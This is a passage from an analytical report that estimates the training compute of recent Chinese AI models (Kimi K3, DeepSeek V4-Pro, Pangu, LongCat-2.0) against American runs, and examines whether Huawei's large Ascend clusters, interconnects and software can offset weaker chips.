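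6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹³ = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Cunningham gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 38.5 trillion tokens, and doesn't explain the difference. The difference matters little because the number of tokens is a guess. Training would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 25 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁵ with 50 trillion. None of these figures includes reinforcement learning.

The reported hardware could have supported a larger run. Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba, according to The Next Web. If these were as fast as H100s, they could perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days, or 5.5 × 10²⁵ in 90 days, at 40% utilisation and 90% uptime. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, but 20,000 H20s would take about eight months to perform the smaller total, so Moonshot probably had faster chips. The US government says that Moonshot also bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell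 chips and rented computing time abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The location of Alibaba's chips is unclear. If they are outside China, Kimi K3 counts as a Chinese run only because its developer is Chinese.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, almost certainly took less compute to train than Kimi K3. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If it was trained on the same 35 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and about the same as LongCat-2.0. Matching the estimate for Kimi K3 would have required 74 trillion tokens. Some of the training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it isn't clear which part.

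ByteDance may be training a larger model. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was working on one with as many as 10 trillion parameters, but Reuters could not verify the report. The model was in early pre-training, which can take three to six months, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. Further training has to follow, so a release is more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

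The report doesn't give the number of parameters the ByteDance model uses per token. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4-Pro use about 3% of theirs, and Kimi K3 uses 3.7%. If the ByteDance model uses a similar share of its 10 trillion parameters, it would use 300 to 370 billion per token, and training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 6.3–7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be about three times the training compute of Kimi K3 and about a seventh that of Grok 4. To pass 10²⁶ FLOP, ByteDance would need to train the model on roughly 45 to 56 trillion tokens.

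### Bounds for 2026

Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run on 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Other parts of the summary seem out of date, since it names a data centre other than Colossus 2 as the largest, but no higher compute estimate is known for any run. Epoch AI had expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and had projected from earlier trends that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. At least one American run in 2026 was probably larger than Grok 4's, but nobody has shown this.

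The size of American data centres gives a rough upper bound on the compute of a training run. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips (H100e). In 90 days, at 40% utilisation and 90% uptime, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100e across all its sites. Under the same assumptions, these chips could perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but OpenAI would have to stop serving its users for the full 90 days.

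If the largest American run of 2026 used at least as much compute as Grok 4 and no more than a 90-day run at a site like New Carlisle, it used between 23 and 89 times the 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated for Kimi K3. If Moonshot used its 20,000 chips for 90 days, the lower bound would drop to 9. The true ratio could be lower still if ByteDance, Alibaba or another company released a larger model without disclosing its compute.

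### The growth trends since January 2025

The growth rates of 2.9-fold a year for China and 4.8-fold for other countries come from Epoch AI's study of January 2025. From 2,361 models, Epoch AI kept only the language and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound) that had entered either group's top ten, leaving 49 from China and 60 from other countries. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of each group's compute, allowing one change of slope. The Chinese line became less steep in October 2021, and the 2.9-fold rate covers the period after that.

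The rates also depend on how the lines are fitted. A different pair of lines, with rates of 3.5 and 4.3, scored slightly better on Epoch AI's main statistical criterion, but the difference was so small that Epoch AI used other tests to decide. At those rates the gap would widen 1.9-fold in three years, less than half as much as at the headline rates.

Epoch AI expected that China, at the headline growth rate of 2.9-fold a year, would need about two years to reach the level of training compute other countries had already reached. That implies the two trend lines were roughly a factor of 8.4 (2.9²) apart in January 2025.

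The largest American training runs stayed close to their trend through the last available estimate. Compute for the single largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, and extending that rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, close to the 5.0 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok 4. The largest Chinese runs seem to have fallen behind their own trend. Doubao-pro used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and growth at the corresponding Chinese rate of 3.1-fold a year would have led to 1.4 × 10²⁶ by July 2026, about six times the estimate for Kimi K3.

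The largest Chinese run has probably grown since 2024, although the public figures show no increase. Alibaba has been keeping more of its models closed, and there is no known compute estimate for the newest Qwen and Doubao models. Individual developers have also scaled up. DeepSeek's pre-training compute tripled between V3 and V4-Pro, growing about 2.3-fold a year, and Kimi K3 used about five times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking had eight months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concluded in April that the gap in training compute had grown, but not dramatically. Later evidence fits that conclusion reasonably well, though the ratio's jump from 1.5 in 2024 to 33 in 2025 was due more to xAI than to any change in China.

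### Why the capability gap is smaller

Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. That lag looks surprisingly short, given that the largest American training run used 20 or 30 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

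Part of the explanation is that a short lag is compatible with a large compute gap. The largest runs grow about fivefold a year, or 2.6-fold in seven months. Training methods also improve. If, for illustration, they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer who reaches that result seven months later needs only about half as much compute. Multiplying the two effects gives a ratio of about 5, so a Chinese developer with equally good methods could stay seven months behind with about a fifth of the compute.

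The remaining mismatch comes partly from comparing Chinese models with the wrong American one. Epoch AI's figures below are from late 2025, and compute is again in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 50 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 0.42 | 145.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 0.49 | 139.6 |
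| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0.40 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 35 | 138.7 |

Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked other developers' improvements in training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Comparing GPT-5 with Qwen3-Max gives a compute ratio of 4.4, about what you would expect from a seven-month lag. Both compute figures are speculative, so the close match may be luck. Even so, the comparison shows that the ratio of 33 is a poor guide to how much less compute China's best models needed than America's best.

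Kimi K2 Thinking is harder to explain this way, because it came close to Qwen3-Max with less than a third of the compute. GPT-5 used 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot and other Chinese developers seem to get a lot out of each FLOP, and the mixture-of-experts design is one reason. If Kimi K3 used all its parameters for every token, training it on the same text would take 27 times as much compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also claims that changes to the architecture, data and training made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

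Efficiency helps China catch up only if American developers don't match it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it matched DeepSeek-R1's score with similar compute. Epoch AI argues that new methods spread in both directions, and that developers with more compute may find them faster because they can run more experiments. It thinks neither inventing methods nor copying them is likely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

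Distillation favours developers that are behind, and Epoch AI roughly guesses that it could reduce the compute they need several-fold. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so distillation doesn't transfer all of a larger model's ability to a small one. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and developers still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

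It isn't known how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3, but The Next Web notes that he gave no evidence. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff not to rely on distillation for short-term gains.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence that a developer can overcome a large compute gap. It scored 57.1 on an independent index from Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months. But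 there is no known compute estimate for either American model, so the size of the gap Moonshot overcame is unknown.

The compute ratio also leaves out the experiments behind a model. Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of that of MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute overall, so comparing only their final runs understates the gap by more than half. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American developers had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which used most of theirs to serve users. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI added that the capability gap might be widening unseen, because American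 companies keep many of their models unreleased. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports both remarks.

The gap between the largest runs also seems wider than the gap between the countries' total chip stocks. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7. If the largest run in each country used the same share of that country's chips, for the same time and with the same efficiency, the compute ratio between the runs would also be about 7, rather than the 23 between Grok 4 and Kimi K3.

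## How many weaker chips are joined into one training cluster

How much a larger cluster would help China depends heavily on how fast the chips can exchange data. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them with fast links. It is good at networking, but most of the evidence that this approach works with tens of thousands of chips comes from Huawei's own simulations and announcements.

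### Dividing the work

A training run consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how each parameter should change (the gradients) and updates it. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need nearly 1,800 years for a run the size of Kimi K3's, and the model wouldn't fit in its memory. Developers therefore combine several ways of dividing the work among many chips.

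In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so all copies stay identical. No copy can start the next step until it has the averages.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across chips. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a large table of parameters, so each chip can hold a slice of the table and calculate part of the result. The chips have to combine their parts before the next layer can begin, in both the forward and backward passes. Developers usually keep these frequent exchanges within a group of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Sequence parallelism, a related method for long texts, gives each chip part of a passage, and the chips swap intermediate results so the model can still relate distant tokens.

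Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages that run on different chips. Each stage sends its output only to the next one, so little data moves between stages, but some stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Developers reduce the idle time by splitting each batch into smaller pieces. With p stages and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. That is 19% with 16 stages and 64 pieces, and 48% with 16 stages and 16 pieces.

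Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. At each layer with experts, tokens travel to the chips that hold their assigned experts, and the results travel back. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and if a few experts receive more tokens than the rest, the other chips can be left waiting for them.

*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu et al., 2025), a Huawei paper, measured how much traffic each method caused in an internal mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters.

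| Method | What it divides | What the chips exchange | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Each layer | Partial results | 52.9% |
| Sequence | Long passages | Intermediate results | 44.1% |
| Expert | Experts | Tokens and the experts' results | 1.5% |
| Data | The batch | Gradients | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | Consecutive layers | Output of each stage | 0.1% |

About 97% of the traffic comes from tensor and sequence parallelism, and developers can mostly keep that traffic among neighbouring chips. Only a small part of the data then has to cross the whole building, which makes very large clusters possible.

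Even so, communication takes up more of each step as a cluster grows. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 100 billion of them per token and processes 16 million tokens per step, and each copy of the model is spread across 512 H100s. Each step requires 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the calculations take 2.4 seconds with 20 copies (about 10,000 chips) and 0.24 seconds with 200 copies (about 100,000 chips).

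Each chip holds about 2 billion parameters, whose gradients occupy 4 gigabytes at 16 bits. To average them across many copies, each chip must send about twice that amount, which takes 0.08 seconds at 100 gigabytes per second with either number of copies. With more copies, however, each gets a tenth as much text per step, so the averaging grows from 3% of the calculating time to about a third. Each copy also has fewer pieces of text to keep its pipeline full. The developer could enlarge the batch to avoid this, but beyond a certain size, extra text per step does little to improve the model.

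Weaker chips make clustering harder. An Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so a developer needs about twice as many for the same arithmetic. The developer must then either run more copies of the model, which increases total gradient traffic, or split each copy across more chips, which adds to the exchanges within each copy. Those exchanges are much more frequent than gradient exchanges.

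### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is the group of chips connected by a system's fastest network. Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 chips in one rack. Each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 to chips outside the rack, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's domains are much larger. The table uses Epoch AI's bandwidth figures, which count one direction only, so the figure for Blackwell is half the one given earlier for the B200.

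| System | Chips in the domain | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Network | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Non-blocking | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Non-blocking | Second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Non-blocking | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 | Hierarchical | Full size unconfirmed |

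CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910C chips over 12 racks, with four more racks for switches. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, it reaches about 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double Nvidia's NVL72, and has 3.6 times as much memory. But it needs more than five times as many chips as the NVL72 and about four times the power. They call Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up systems.

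Huawei's 16-rack system also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, because copper cables can't carry such fast signals far enough to connect the racks. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production, because the transceivers and extra switches made it too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Huawei seems to have accepted these drawbacks because its individual chips weren't fast enough.

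It is unclear whether Huawei has delivered a full-size Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which has 8,192 chips. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets covering about 1,000 square metres, with a commercial rollout planned for the last quarter of 2026. In September 2026, Huawei said Atlas 950 systems were already in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* points out that the one Huawei had shown in July had 1,024 chips.

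Huawei's own cloud service also uses the smaller size, clusters of 1,024 chips, and is due to start on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei expects many Chinese developers to begin training in 2027 on systems with the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory.

Huawei may also be moving away from ever larger domains. It had announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips for late 2027, but the Ascend 960 system it presented in September 2026 has 4,096, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). With chips twice as fast as the Atlas 950's, it would match that system's full peak speed. It isn't clear whether the smaller system replaces the larger one or is only the first version.

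### Non-blocking and hierarchical networks

The NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384 both have non-blocking networks, in which every chip can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips it is sending to. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running finished models, claims that bandwidth between CloudMatrix's eight-chip machines is less than 3% lower than inside them.

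Doing the same for 8,192 chips would take a huge number of switches and cables, so Huawei uses a hierarchy with fast links between neighbours and less capacity over longer distances. The Atlas 950's 1 TB/s is the rate at which each chip can send data into this network. Two distant chips may exchange data much more slowly, especially when thousands of others are using the same links.

In Huawei's UB-Mesh design, a board holds eight chips and a rack holds eight boards. Each of the rack's 64 chips is cabled directly to the other seven on its board and to seven chips on the other boards. Sixteen racks in a four-by-four grid form a pod of 1,024 chips, with direct links between racks in the same row or column. Switches connect eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips, and a slower data-centre network can extend the cluster to 100,000 or more.

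Each chip in UB-Mesh has 72 data lanes, 16 of which leave the rack by default. If the Atlas 950 divides its 1 TB/s per chip the same way, each chip has only about 220 GB/s of bandwidth out of the rack. That is still more than twice what Nvidia provides per chip outside an NVL72 rack. A direct link between two racks has 128 lanes, or two per chip. If all 64 chips in one rack sent data to the next rack over that link, each would get about 28 GB/s, or 3% of the advertised 1 TB/s. Routing some of the data through other racks would help if the links along the way had spare capacity.

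This matters much less if the software keeps most of the traffic inside the racks. Liao and colleagues simulated training on 8,192 chips and found that a hierarchical network inside the racks came within 7% of the speed of a non-blocking one. In a second simulation of about 64,000 chips, speed per chip stayed above 95% of its level in a much smaller cluster. The design also eliminates 98% of the large switches and 93% of the optical modules.

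These results are encouraging for Huawei, but they come from an in-house simulator that the company matched to prototype hardware. The mixture-of-experts models in the tests had only 16 or 32 experts, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 in each mixture-of-experts layer. Spreading that many experts over many racks creates the type of traffic that a hierarchical network handles least well. Liao and colleagues describe ways to reduce this traffic but don't report a test with so many experts.

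Huawei has also announced two SuperClusters, each of which would join multiple SuperPoDs. The first, based on the Atlas 950, would have more than 500,000 chips, and a later one, based on the Atlas 960, would have more than a million. Neither is known to have been delivered. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster would need at least 62 full-size SuperPoDs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about 320,000 of the 950DT chips in all of 2026. Even if Huawei built the whole Atlas 950 SuperCluster, 500,000 of these chips would equal about 250,000 H100e, roughly a third of the estimated capacity of Anthropic's site in New Carlisle.

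Two other Chinese companies, JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads, plan to build a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*.

### Failures and slow chips

Chips in a training run must wait for one another's results, so one failure can stop them all. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 chips in which any chip failure forced the team to restart the whole job. The team kept four spare machines alongside the 60 in use. After each hardware failure, it swapped in a spare and resumed from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of everything needed to continue.

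Meta's Llama 3 run is old, but its record of failures is unusually detailed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The cluster had 16,384 H100s, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), which gives:

16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per interruption

Hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions. Faulty chips accounted for 30% and their high-bandwidth memory for another 17%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta still kept uptime above 90%, so the average interruption stopped training for at most 19 minutes. The next table applies Meta's failure rate to larger clusters, assuming that failures grow in proportion to the number of chips.

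| Chips | Time between interruptions | Average loss that would leave 90% uptime |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| 50,000 | 61 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 200,000 | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

If each interruption still wasted 19 minutes, uptime would fall to about 70% with 50,000 chips, and a run on 200,000 would make no progress. That time includes finding the fault, restarting and repeating the work done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the repeated work averages five minutes. At 200,000 chips, the developer would have to save a checkpoint at least every three minutes, even if finding the fault and restarting took no time. Checkpoints are also large, typically 12 bytes or more per parameter, so one for a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up over 30 terabytes.

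Failure rates vary a lot between clusters. Meta's earlier OPT run, on 992 older A100 chips, had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks, or at least one per 8,300 chip-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, which is nearly the same rate. At about 8,000 chip-hours per failure, a cluster of 200,000 chips would average less than three minutes between interruptions. Failure rates for large Ascend clusters do not seem to be public. Matching 100,000 H100s in 8-bit training would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, which would halve the time between interruptions if each chip failed as often as an H100.

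Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping checkpoints in the memory of other machines instead of on slow storage, or by letting the remaining copies of the model continue when one fails. UB-Mesh includes a spare chip in every rack and uses mostly short electrical cables, which fail less often than optical ones. Liao and colleagues estimate that the network of an 8,192-chip UB-Mesh system would fail every 98.5 hours, compared with every 13.8 hours for a conventional design. This estimate excludes failures of the chips themselves. It may also not apply to the Atlas 950, because Huawei describes the links between its cabinets as all-optical, while UB-Mesh uses electrical cables between neighbouring racks.

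Chinese companies have already run large clusters of Nvidia chips. ByteDance kept uptime at 97% for three months on 9,600 of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. If ByteDance's chips failed as often as Meta's, each interruption stopped training for about 10 minutes. That is an excellent result for 9,600 chips, but a cluster of 200,000 would be interrupted far more often, and 10-minute delays would take up nearly two-thirds of its time. American developers have had to solve this problem too, and several have built clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

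A slow chip can also hold up a run, because the others have to wait for it to finish its part. If each chip had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being slow in any given step, at least one would be slow in about 10% of steps with 10,000 chips and in 86% with 200,000. The cause may be heat, a bad cable or another program on the same machine. *TrainMover* cites research in which network problems and competing programs slowed training by 35% on average. Some faults produce wrong numbers without stopping the chip, and engineers may notice only when the model's error suddenly jumps.

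### What Huawei's software has to do

Developers usually write training programs in a framework such as PyTorch, and Huawei's CANN software translates them into instructions for Ascend chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes CANN's three main layers. The driver controls the chips and sets up communication between them, the runtime manages memory and schedules calculations, and the libraries contain ready-made routines for common operations, including the data exchanges between chips that parallel training requires. A separate graph engine merges operations and plans memory use so that the chips spend less time moving data.

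Weaknesses in any of this software reduce utilisation. If poor routines made operations that normally take 10% of a step run five times slower, the step would take 1.4 times as long, and utilisation would drop from 40% to 29%. The software also has to send data while the chips are still calculating. In the earlier 100,000-chip example, a step took 0.24 seconds of calculation and 0.08 seconds of gradient exchange. Good software can run most of the exchange during the calculation, but without any overlap the step would take a third longer than the calculation alone. On a hierarchical network, the software also has to place each tensor-parallel group within a rack, or the group's constant exchanges will congest the slower links between racks.

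Huawei's paper calls the move from existing frameworks to Ascend almost frictionless, but its tests cover only inference. In contrast, Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend and couldn't complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. Software can make a large difference even on good hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which changing the inference software on an Nvidia system raised its output almost fivefold.

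CANN will probably improve as more developers use it, because export controls give them a strong reason to help fix it. But the Ascend 950 has a new architecture, and Tom's Hardware suggests that developers may have to redesign much of the software they wrote for older Ascends. After that, the chip should be easier to program, because it can run programs in a way closer to Nvidia's chips.

### Can a better system replace better chips?

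The blogger leonliao, in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, argues that Huawei's strategy can't be judged by comparing single chips, because large training runs also depend on memory, links, software and reliability. Huawei can't match Nvidia's chips, but its decades of experience with optical networks and telecom equipment let it put more chips in a domain, pool their memory and make the whole system work more like one computer. China's ample electricity makes the extra power consumption easier to accept.

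leonliao doesn't claim that Huawei has already succeeded. He calls the approach unproven at the frontier, says that CANN is far behind CUDA and warns that a product roadmap is not a measured result.

Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive at the system level, and that large domains could partly make up for its weaker chips. Mixture-of-experts models could benefit most, because spreading the experts over more chips gives the model more memory and each chip less work. But Epoch AI doesn't think this removes the disadvantage, because a larger domain brings more communication, more complicated software and more parts that can fail. Nvidia could also build a hierarchical network for thousands of chips, but it has less need to, because 72 of its faster chips can handle much of the communication-heavy work inside one rack. Nvidia is enlarging its domains too, with a 576-chip system due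 in 2028.

Epoch AI's position on the compute ratio is more convincing. CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72 because it contains more than five times as many chips, and better networking doesn't give a country short of chips any more of them. It can raise utilisation and make it practical to use more of the country's chips in one run. But raising utilisation from 30% to 50%, the bottom and top of the usual range, would improve a run by a factor of only 1.7. That gain would be valuable, but far too small to close a 20-fold or larger gap on its own.

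Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how close it could come to such a gain. These include bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half when all its chips send at once, and the bandwidth between pairs of chips at different distances. Outsiders would also need the utilisation and failure rate of a full 8,192-chip SuperPoD during weeks of training, and of several SuperPoDs working on the same run.

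## Large training runs carried out on Chinese chips

Developers say they have completed at least two training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP on Chinese chips. Huawei described a run for its Pangu Ultra model in April 2025, and Meituan announced one for LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. Each run used about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. No outsider is known to have confirmed which chips the companies used or how efficiently the chips ran.

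The table also includes Pangu Ultra MoE, because Huawei published a detailed account of how it trained this mixture-of-experts model on Ascend. The figures come from the developers, except those marked "est.", which are outside estimates explained below.

| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Huawei, April 2025 | Huawei, May 2025 | Meituan, June 2026 |
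| Chips | 8,192 Ascends | About 6,000 Ascends | More than 50,000 Chinese chips, maker unnamed |
| Total parameters | 135 billion | 718 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 135 billion | 39 billion | About 48 billion |
| Tokens | 13.2 trillion | Unclear | More than 35 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ (est.) | 0.3 × 10²⁵ with 13.2 trillion tokens (est.) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (est.) |
| Utilisation | Over 52% | 30% | Undisclosed |
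| Duration | At least 77 days (est.) | 105 days with 13.2 trillion tokens (est.) | About 33 days (est.) |

### Huawei's Pangu models

Pangu Ultra is a dense model with 135 billion parameters. With the 13.2 trillion tokens that Huawei gives in *Pangu Ultra* (2025), the standard formula gives:

6 × 1.35 × 10¹¹ × 1.32 × 10¹³ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 28% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Huawei's own figure is 29%. Each of the 8,192 chips had 64 gigabytes of memory, which matches the Ascend 910B.

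Huawei reports a utilisation of over 52%, slightly above the usual range for large runs. Much of the work went into reducing the time chips sat idle. Huawei ran 128 copies of the model, each split into eight stages, so a batch of 2,048 passages left only 16 for each copy. With the simplest schedule, the chips would have been idle for 7 ÷ 23, or 30%, of the time. Huawei instead divided each chip's share of the model into six smaller slices, so text reaches the last chip sooner and the idle time falls to 7 ÷ 103, or 6.8%.

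This would be hard to repeat on a much larger cluster. With eight times as many copies and the same batch, each copy would have only two passages, and the improved schedule would still leave the chips idle 37% of the time. Enlarging the batch would help only up to a point.

At 52% of the 910B's listed peak, the run would have taken 77 days without interruptions.

In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reports much lower utilisation for the mixture-of-experts model, at 30% on about 6,000 chips. This figure is more relevant to the compute ratio because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan all use mixture-of-experts designs for their largest models.

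Huawei chose the architecture of Pangu Ultra MoE to suit its Ascend 910B chip. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 possible models on the chip and picked one that was predicted to run fast in both training and inference. Ascend chips have high arithmetic speed relative to their memory and link bandwidth, so they do better with wide layers, which need more calculation for each byte moved. The simulator predicted that a training step would take 15.5 seconds, and the actual step took 17.2 seconds.

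Even with a model designed for the chip, utilisation on about 4,000 chips was only 18.9% at first. Huawei's engineers raised it by 59%, to about 30%, in four stages. Better memory management first raised it by 16%, and overlapping communication with calculation brought the total gain to 29%. Removing delays in the ordinary processors that send instructions to the Ascends brought the total gain to 49%, and merging small operations added the rest. None of these changes needed a better chip, so a good part of Ascend's disadvantage lies in software and can shrink. But Huawei's own engineers needed all four stages to reach the bottom of the usual range for large runs.

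The 30% figure may also be too high. Huawei says the system processed 1.46 million tokens a second. By the standard formula, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 57 trillion per chip, which is 15% of the 910B's listed peak of 376 trillion. The discrepancy may be because Huawei used a slower version of the chip or counted the attention computation, which the formula leaves out. An H100 at 40% utilisation delivers nearly 400 trillion FLOP/s, about seven times as much as each of Huawei's chips.

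Huawei ran the benchmark tests in both papers, and it has an interest in good results because it sells the Ascend. In those tests, the two Pangu models roughly match DeepSeek-R1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, for example, Pangu Ultra scored 80.8% and R1 79.8%.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan's account is more credible than Huawei's because Meituan doesn't sell the chips it used, though it has invested in AI chip companies. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task). Meituan says it used them for both the full training run and large-scale deployment, but doesn't say whether it used them for the smaller experiments that come before a run. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the cluster had more than 50,000 Chinese-made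 chips.

Cunningham estimates the compute with the standard formula:

6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³ = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is approximate. LongCat-2.0 uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters per token, depending on how difficult the text is, with an average of 48 billion. The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, which may have been significant because Meituan trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens in passages of up to a million tokens.

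#### Which chips, and for how long

Cunningham infers from the chips' memory that Meituan used Ascend 910Bs or similar chips from another Chinese company. Meituan said that its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that this was the main bottleneck. The 910B has 64 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128 and the versions of the Ascend 950 have between 112 and 144.

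*The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) had reported a few weeks earlier that several independent observers thought the chips were 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. Both accounts could be partly right. A 910C has two processor dies, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 376 trillion FLOP/s, the same as a 910B. Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines. With eight chips in each machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in a CloudMatrix. If Meituan counted each die of a 910C as one accelerator, it had about 25,000 of these chips.

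Either way, the cluster would have had the same peak speed. To estimate how long the run took, Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, from Huawei's experience with Pangu Ultra MoE, and considers values from 40% to 75% for uptime. With an uptime of 60%, the cluster would have performed:

50,000 × 3.76 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 0.60 = 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

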